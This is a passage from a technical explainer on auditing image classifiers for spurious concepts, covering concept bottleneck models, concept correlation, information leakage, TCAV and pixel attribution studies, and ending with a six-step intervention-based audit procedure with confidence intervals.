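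However, the weights apply to the units, and a unit named after the concept it was trained to predict may not detect that concept. Koh and colleagues suggest checking units on held-out images, but warn that a model can pass this check by learning a spurious correlation that also holds in those images. On the 90/10 bars, a "red" unit that detects only orientation would be right 90% of the time.

### When one concept stands in for another

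In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) erased the bill from a CUB photograph of a bird. Three units for bill concepts still gave high outputs, and two did so even when the whole head was removed.

One cause may be that concepts occur together. In CUB, birds with a blue forehead usually have a blue crown. Heidemann and colleagues compared each unit's accuracy on images with both or neither of two concepts to its accuracy on images with only one. The more strongly the two concepts were correlated, the less accurate the units were on images with only one.

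They also defined 43 concepts for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Some of these can't be separated, because the stop sign is the only octagonal sign and the only one with the word "stop". Only 18 of the 903 pairs of concepts had enough images for the comparison. The digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. In one example, erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the output of either unit, while erasing the 2 changed both.

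The researchers controlled the correlation by generating pictures that each contained two to four of six shapes, such as cubes, cones and toruses (rings). They trained networks on pictures in which two of the shapes were linked and tested them on pictures in which no shapes were linked. When the torus and the icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together in training, the torus unit was 99.5% accurate and the icosphere unit was 43.1% accurate.

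The second figure is close to the score of a unit that had learned the wrong shape. If pictures contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, a unit that detects toruses would be right about icospheres 44% of the time. In six of the 15 possible pairs, one unit scored between 43% and 47%. In other pairs, such as cube and sphere (66% and 78%), both units learned something but neither learned its shape well.

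Accuracy also fell for concepts outside the linked pair. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77%. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy to about 98%, but did not reliably improve accuracy for the linked concepts.

For those, Heidemann and colleagues gave extra weight during training to pictures that contained only one of the two linked shapes:

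| Concept | Linked concept | Correlation | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

Weighting recovers only part of the loss, and each dataset had just one linked pair, whereas real datasets have many. Weighting also applies to a link between a concept and a class. On the 90/10 bars, counting each green horizontal and red vertical bar nine times would remove the link between colour and orientation. At 99/1, each of these bars would have to count 99 times, which might lead a large network to memorise the few exceptions.

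### When the class stands in for the concept

If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network can also get all the labels right by recognising the species. Koh and colleagues relabelled CUB this way, by majority vote, because they found its concept labels noisy. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. This shortcut affects much of the field, because 72 of the 123 papers that *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed used CUB.

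In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested for this shortcut with 38,400 generated pictures of familiar species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. A bottleneck model that was 95.9% accurate on the same kinds of attributes in CUB photographs detected it only 40.8% of the time. In 48.4% of the pictures, the model still reported the original attribute.

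The low detection rate alone could mean that the units work poorly on generated pictures. The second result is more informative because it suggests that the model inferred the attribute from the rest of the bird. With each photograph labelled individually, detection fell to 32.8%. Separate networks for each concept detected the new attribute in only 0.39% of cases and never predicted the old one, probably because they nearly always output "absent".

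### Using the class label to remove confounding

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) uses instrumental variables, a technique borrowed from economics. The technique applies when a hidden factor affects both a treatment and its outcome. An instrument is a third variable that affects the treatment but has no connection to the hidden factor. Researchers predict the treatment from the instrument and use the prediction in place of the actual treatment, which leaves out the variation caused by the hidden factor.

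Here the instrument is the class label, y. In Bahadori and Heckerman's causal graph, the label influences the true concept, d, and both influence the image. A hidden factor, u, such as lighting, influences the image and the concept label that an annotator writes down, c:

d = f₁(y) + noise

c = d + h(u)

They assume that u is independent of y. The average concept label for a class is then f₁(y) plus a constant, so the hidden factor no longer distorts comparisons between classes. The method has four steps:

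1. Replace each image's concept labels with the averages for its class.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Train the final step to predict the class from the network's outputs.
4. Subtract each concept's overall average, and rank the concepts for an image by what remains.

This can correct annotators' mistakes. In one CUB photograph of a pelagic cormorant, an annotator marked the back and upper tail as definitely green, probably because of reflections. The species averages for green on these parts were 0.12 and 0.07, and the method predicted 0.11 and 0.16.

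On CUB, the correct species was among the model's top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. The correlation between the predicted concepts and the class averages rose from 0.406 to 0.508, but this is weak evidence because the method trains the network to predict those averages. When Bahadori and Heckerman removed the lowest-ranked concepts and retrained the final step, accuracy held up better with their ranking than with the ordinary one. But any unit that helps predict the class would do well on this test, whether or not it detects the concept it is named after.

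Synthetic data allows a more direct test because the true concepts are known. The method recovered them better than ordinary training did, and more data did not remove the error from ordinary training. However, the data was generated to satisfy the method's assumption that the class and the hidden factor are independent.

If the hidden factor is linked to the class, the average concept label becomes

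E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u) | y]

The last term now differs between classes, so the confounding remains. Independence is doubtful even in the bird photographs, because photographs of a species that lives on water often include reflections. The method therefore addresses confounding between the concept and the image, but not between the concept and the class.

The assumption fails for the 90/10 bars. If red is coded as 1 and green as 0, the average is 0.9 for horizontal bars and 0.1 for vertical ones. Step 1 gives every horizontal bar a colour label of 0.9, including the green ones. The network in step 2 can match these labels perfectly by detecting orientation and ignoring colour. Step 3 classifies every bar correctly, and step 4 gives "red" a score of +0.4 for every horizontal bar and −0.4 for every vertical one.

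Step 1 relabels the green horizontal and red vertical bars, which erases the only evidence that could separate colour from orientation. The explanation would then give redness as the reason for "horizontal", even though recolouring a bar would not change the prediction.

Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the averaged labels for TCAV as well. In the two-unit network with a correlation of 0.8, this would increase the tilt. The mean-difference vector for "red" would lie 51° from the colour axis instead of 39°, and the least-squares vector 80° instead of 10°.

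None of this is a mistake if the graph is right. Bahadori and Heckerman say that the choice between their method and that of Goyal and colleagues depends on which assumptions fit the problem.

### Information leakage

A unit can predict its concept correctly and still carry other information that the final step uses. This is called information leakage. For example, suppose a "red" unit gives these outputs:

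| Bar | Output of the "red" unit |
|---|---|
| Red horizontal | 0.95 |
| Red vertical | 0.85 |
| Green horizontal | 0.15 |
| Green vertical | 0.05 |

The unit called "red" identifies every colour correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. But its exact values also reveal the orientation, so a flexible final step could classify every bar correctly using this unit alone.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong signs of leakage in knee X-ray models trained with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Training g and f together gave errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts, so the single unit must have carried much more information than its concept.

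Training f separately, on the true concept labels, removed most of this advantage. A common compromise is to train g first and then train f on its outputs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this still leaks information. They trained two units to detect the digits 4 and 5 using images that contained neither. A second network then predicted from the two units' outputs whether each digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%, because the outputs varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5.

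Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the class depended equally on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. Predicting the class from the true values of those two would give an AUC of 0.875 (AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, and 1 is perfect). The model reached 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third concept.

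One remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before the final step, which would erase the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded units can carry unintended information when there are enough of them. Rounding also can't correct a "red" unit that has learned orientation. Some designs also let information bypass the concept units, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts as another form of leakage. In these designs, the weights on the concepts explain only part of the prediction.

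Since accuracy can hide leakage, recent work has tried to measure it directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a unit reveals about the class with how much the true concept reveals:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. A companion score measures leakage for pairs of concepts.

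Parisini and colleagues compared CTL with how much accuracy a model lost when all its concept units were replaced with their true values. Across eight datasets, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84. In one case, two models predicted every concept and class correctly, but after the replacement one lost 67 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost none. A large loss shows leakage, but a model that loses no accuracy may still have it.

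CTL becomes less sensitive as class-concept confounding gets stronger, because the true concept already reveals most of the class. For a "red" unit that reveals orientation perfectly, CTL is 0.47 on the 90/10 bars, 0.08 at 99/1 and 0 at 100/0. On test bars with balanced colours, it would be 1. Auditors should therefore calculate CTL on balanced images if they can.

Other measures of leakage have limits too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the class, starting with the concepts least related to it. This comparison also can detect little leakage when the true concepts already predict the class well. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues validated their measure mainly on synthetic data and left real datasets to future work.

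### Setting the unit and changing the image

For a bottleneck model, we can compare how the class output changes when someone switches the "red" unit from 0 to 1 by hand with how it changes when someone recolours the bar from green to red. The second change is the causal concept effect. Skirzyński and colleagues call the two kinds of change confirmation and manipulation, but they study them as ways for people to correct a model.

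Suppose the output for "horizontal" is w₁ times the "red" unit plus w₂ times the "horizontal" unit. Recolouring a bar from green to red changes the "red" unit by p and the "horizontal" unit by q. Then

effect of setting the unit = w₁

effect of recolouring = w₁p + w₂q

If both units match their names, p is 1, q is 0 and the two effects are equal. The table shows some invented cases:

| What the units have learned | w₁ | w₂ | p | q | Setting the unit | Recolouring |
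|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match their names | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Red" has learned orientation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Horizontal" has partly learned colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both faults at once | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the weights assign importance to a concept that the classifier doesn't use, and in the third they assign none to a concept that it relies on. In the last row, the two effects agree by coincidence, so auditors should also record how much each unit changes when the bar is recoloured.

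The values used to set the unit matter too. On CUB, Koh and colleagues switched a unit on or off by setting it to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in the training data. For the leaky "red" unit on the 90/10 bars, these percentiles would be 0.95 and 0.05, the unit's values for red horizontal and green vertical bars respectively. Switching the unit between these values would change the predicted class, even though recolouring a bar would not.

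It is safer to copy the unit's value from the recoloured version of the same bar. For a horizontal bar, the leaky unit would move between 0.95 and 0.15, and the predicted class would stay the same. In the table's last row, copying the "red" unit's value would change nothing, which shows that the whole effect of recolouring passes through the unit named "horizontal".

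## Auditing a classifier for spurious concepts: false alarms and misses

An auditor often receives a finished classifier without knowing which concepts to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) imagine an engineer who does not know that her network detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image. An explanation method can miss the tag, or it can raise a false alarm about a concept that the network ignores. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods for both errors.

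### Classifiers with a planted concept

The tests covered three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. For each task, the researchers planted a spurious concept (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. In one version, every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group carried the tag.

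They then checked that the network relied on the concept. They added the concept to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the marked class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the marked class. They called a network reliant if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three concepts.

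Like CaCE, the spurious score comes from an intervention, but it counts changed decisions instead of averaging changes in probability. A "normal" network may still change its decision on almost a tenth of the images. Networks with scores between 0.1 and 0.85 were left out, so the results give little evidence about moderate reliance on a spurious concept, which is probably harder to detect.

Three measures compare the explanations:

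| Measure | Explanations compared | What close agreement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | A reliant network's, on images with the concept, and an ideal one that marks only the concept | The method finds a concept that the user is looking for |
| Cause for concern | A reliant and a normal network's, on images without the concept | The method gives no warning if the user doesn't know about the concept |
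| False alarm | A normal and a reliant network's, on images with the concept | The method may credit a concept that the network ignores |

### Results for TCAV

For bone age, Adebayo and colleagues fitted CAVs to the planted concepts and to six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine. They used 325 images per concept and refitted each CAV 100 times. They then used a statistical test to check whether two sets of TCAV scores could have come from the same distribution.

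TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for the planted concept directly. The scores for the six medical concepts did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a planted concept and normal networks, whichever concept was planted. An engineer who tested only medical concepts such as finger joints and wrists would therefore have had no reason to suspect that a network relied on the tag.

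The false-alarm result is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, since its scores indicated that the normal networks did not rely on the planted concepts. But in their table, the difference on this measure is not significant. By their definition, that would mean normal and reliant networks had similar explanations, which would be a bad result, so the conclusion must rest on some other comparison. They plot the normal networks' TCAV scores without printing the values, so readers can't check how close the tag's score was to the neutral 0.5.

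Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't apply to the error on BARS, which arose with confounded images. The normal networks learned from images without the planted concepts, and a tag pasted evenly across the classes in the concept images should not tilt the CAV towards any class. The result therefore suggests only that TCAV can be safe for an artificial mark with no link to the class.

### Results for pixel attributions

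The researchers also tested four methods that score each pixel's influence on the output: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods.

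| Planted concept and measure | Bone age | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Tag, normal network compared with the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Blur, known signal detection | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

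The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. For dogs, the normal network's plain gradient maps matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better than the reliant network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag on such a map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. None of the methods reliably highlighted the blur.

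Guided backpropagation was best at detecting the tag, but its maps for normal networks also came closest to the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that maps from methods of this type hardly depend on a network's later layers. Such maps may mostly show what is visually prominent in the image.

The cause-for-concern figures are less conclusive than the paper suggests. For the other three methods they lie between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps of reliant and normal networks differed on images without the tag. The maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, but the tables don't include that comparison. In any case, an auditor with a single classifier has no normal network to compare it with.

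An attribution map of a test image can't mark a concept that the image doesn't contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. The network misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and an ordinary attribution map didn't indicate why. The researchers then identified the training image that had most influenced the decision and found that the pixels responsible for its influence lay on the red patch. This is only one example, but it suggests that training images can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for.

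Adebayo and colleagues found a method that ranks whole training images by influence less encouraging. The method revealed the planted concept only if the user chose a test image that contained the concept. For networks that relied on the concept, more of the top-ranked images came from the test image's own class, which could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

### What people conclude from explanations

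In a study from the same paper, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model, and some had been told about possible spurious concepts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Reliant, not told | Reliant, told |
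|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the spurious concept did not reject the classifier that relied on it, whichever explanation method they used. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, and Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible concepts.

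The explanations somewhat helped the uninformed participants, who rated the reliant classifier 3 with any explanation and 4 with predictions only. TCAV's advantage is also smaller than it first appears, because informed participants' ratings of the normal and reliant classifiers differed by one point with both TCAV and SmoothGrad, and TCAV's ratings were lower for both classifiers. The warning may itself have caused some false alarms, since the median rating of the normal classifier fell from 4 to 3 even among participants who saw only predictions.

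Whether someone would recommend a classifier doesn't reliably show whether they have noticed a fault in it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly whether each of five attributes was relevant to a classifier's decisions.

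Their classifier used the position of the legs to distinguish two kinds of animal made of blocks. It also relied on the animal's colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of the blocks. The background had no systematic effect. Each participant saw one type of explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 participants whose responses the researchers kept. Guessing would give 50%.

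| Explanation shown | All five attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the classifier's output | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The counterfactual images led to fewer misses about colour but more false alarms about the background. The image generator had also changed the background, about a tenth as much as the colour, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. The poor result for concepts applies only in part to TCAV, because these concepts had no names. Participants had to infer them from highlighted regions that often covered the whole animal, so they could not tell whether a concept referred to the animal's colour or its shape.

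In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people rated a simulated system that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Five similar images were shown to explain each decision. If all five had the same background as the original, that was a sign the system used the background. Although the instructions warned that too much similarity could be a problem, average ratings did not differ significantly between repeated backgrounds (55.0 out of 100) and varied ones (53.6). Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds. In Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), people also failed to distinguish usefully general concepts from wrong ones. The participants in the 2026 study were not experts in AI or railways, and experts might have done better.

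Letting people change the concepts may help more than showing them an explanation. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could only read a bottleneck model's concepts agreed with its predictions 81% of the time, 11 percentage points above its accuracy. Experts who could correct the concepts agreed with its initial predictions 66% of the time, 4 points below its accuracy. Laypeople, however, agreed with the model more when they could make corrections, and their answers did not always improve.

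### An audit in six steps

Since people rarely notice a fault they have not been told about, an audit should not depend on someone looking through explanations and spotting it. The following procedure tests each concept directly:

1. List the candidate concepts, along with a few that should have no effect, and decide how large an effect would matter.
2. Count the training images for every combination of class and concept.
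3. Use the class and concept counts in the test images to work out the conditional difference that a perfect concept-blind classifier would get, and compare it with the measured one.
4. Fit CAVs on balanced concept images, and record how much the TCAV scores vary between fits.
5. Switch the concept on and off in test images, and have people check the edits.
6. Report the effect for each class with an interval, and name the two states compared.

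The second, third and fourth steps take relatively little effort and help decide which concepts to edit first, but only the fifth shows whether the classifier uses a concept.

The audit can only test concepts that are on the list made in the first step. Good sources for the list include the classifier's mistakes and the people who collected the images, who may know which hospital, scanner or season each class came from. Software can add to the list but can't be trusted to complete it. ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, isolated the planted tag in only 25% of the images that Adebayo and colleagues examined, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, a program that names candidate concepts for a classifier. The researchers checked some of the candidates by adding them to images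 and seeing whether the classifier predicted a class that was not there.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They have a language model propose attributes and test them on generated and edited images. The method outperformed simpler automated ones on 130 classifiers with known, built-in reliances. It did less well on classifiers that responded to either of two attributes, finding both in only one case out of five. Li and colleagues think it stopped searching after finding the first. Human auditors can make the same mistake, so they should test every concept on their list even after finding a problem with one.

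Another quick check uses images that break the usual link between class and concept. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes examples that contain a cue but don't have the label it usually accompanies. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often for these examples than when the cue is absent. For the hospital tag, the check would measure how often the classifier assigns tagged X-rays of older patients to the pre-puberty group.

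*UNMASK* drops cues that fail this test before editing any images, which is risky when there are few such examples. Suppose the tag raises the rate of this mistake from 5% to 20%, and there are only ten tagged X-rays of older patients. Even with a large comparison group, a test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 38% of the time. It is safer to use the test result to decide which cues to edit first.

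The same applies to TCAV scores. Suppose there are 50 candidate concepts and the classifier uses five of them. A screening method that flags 80% of the used concepts and 20% of the others lists 13 concepts, including nine false alarms, and misses one used concept. A looser threshold might flag all five used concepts and 40% of the others, for a list of 23. Editing the extra ten concepts takes time, but it will expose the false alarms. Later steps in the audit would not recover the used concept missed at the stricter threshold.

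### Putting an interval on the effect

The standard error of the average effect is the standard deviation of the differences within counterfactual pairs, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives

0.2 / √1,000 ≈ 0.006

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.012, on either side of the average effect. If the average effect is 0.03, the interval runs from about 0.018 to 0.042. With 500 pairs in each of two classes and the same standard deviation, the interval for each class would be ±0.018.

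Pairing makes the estimate much more precise because each image serves as its own comparison. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 0.45 across images. Comparing 1,000 images that have the concept with 1,000 different images that lack it would give a standard error of 0.020, about three times that of the paired estimate, even if there were no confounding.

The classifier may rely on the concept even if the interval includes zero. With only 20 pairs, the interval would extend about 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with an effect of 0.09. If the auditor decided in the first step that effects larger than 0.05 in either direction matter, the whole interval must lie between −0.05 and 0.05 to support a finding that any reliance on the concept is too small to matter.

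The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of images. It doesn't account for unintended changes made by the edits, or for differences between this network and another trained in the same way. If several pairs come from the same patient or scene, the calculation should treat them as one group, or the interval will be too narrow.

A small average change can also hide large changes in a few images, so the report should include the share of decisions that changed. In Sixt and colleagues' classifier, changing the shape of the blocks moved the output in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it in random directions. The share alone makes the two look almost equally important, because changing the shape reversed 3.9% of decisions and changing the background reversed 2.6%. Testing a few concepts that should have no effect provides a baseline by showing how many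 reversals to expect from the classifier's general instability.

### Four possible outcomes

Comparing the explanation with the intervention gives four outcomes:

| Explanation | Intervention | What to conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the concept | Effect large enough to matter | The classifier uses the concept | Take the size of the effect from the intervention; repair the classifier or restrict its use, then measure again |
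| Credits the concept | No important effect | False alarm | Leave the classifier alone; check the concept images and the size of the derivatives |
| Does not credit the concept | Effect large enough to matter | Miss | Treat the classifier as reliant; don't use the same explanation method to clear other concepts |
| Does not credit the concept | No important effect | No important reliance on this concept in the images tested | Record the interval and the images used; test again if the classifier or its setting changes |

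If the interval contains both zero and an effect large enough to matter, none of these rows applies and the auditor needs more pairs. If nobody can edit the concept, the explanation remains a hypothesis, and the best available test is to run the classifier on new images in which the concept is not correlated with the class.

A false alarm can lead a team to discard a sound classifier, or to use time and data retraining it. Trying to repair the classifier may also damage it. In the two-unit network, removing a tilted vector made a classifier that had ignored colour respond to it. A false alarm can also cause a miss. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of saliency map studies, describes AI experts who found an apparent problem from a few examples and then stopped looking for other problems.

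The harm of a miss often appears only after the classifier is in use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* mentions a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of signs of disease in the lungs. Such a detector can look accurate until another hospital uses it. Li and colleagues used their program to find that YOLOv8, an object detector they tested for autonomous driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Such a system is most likely to overlook people who cross elsewhere.

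A radiologist's review may be a weak safeguard against a spurious concept that the audit has missed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 images, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.
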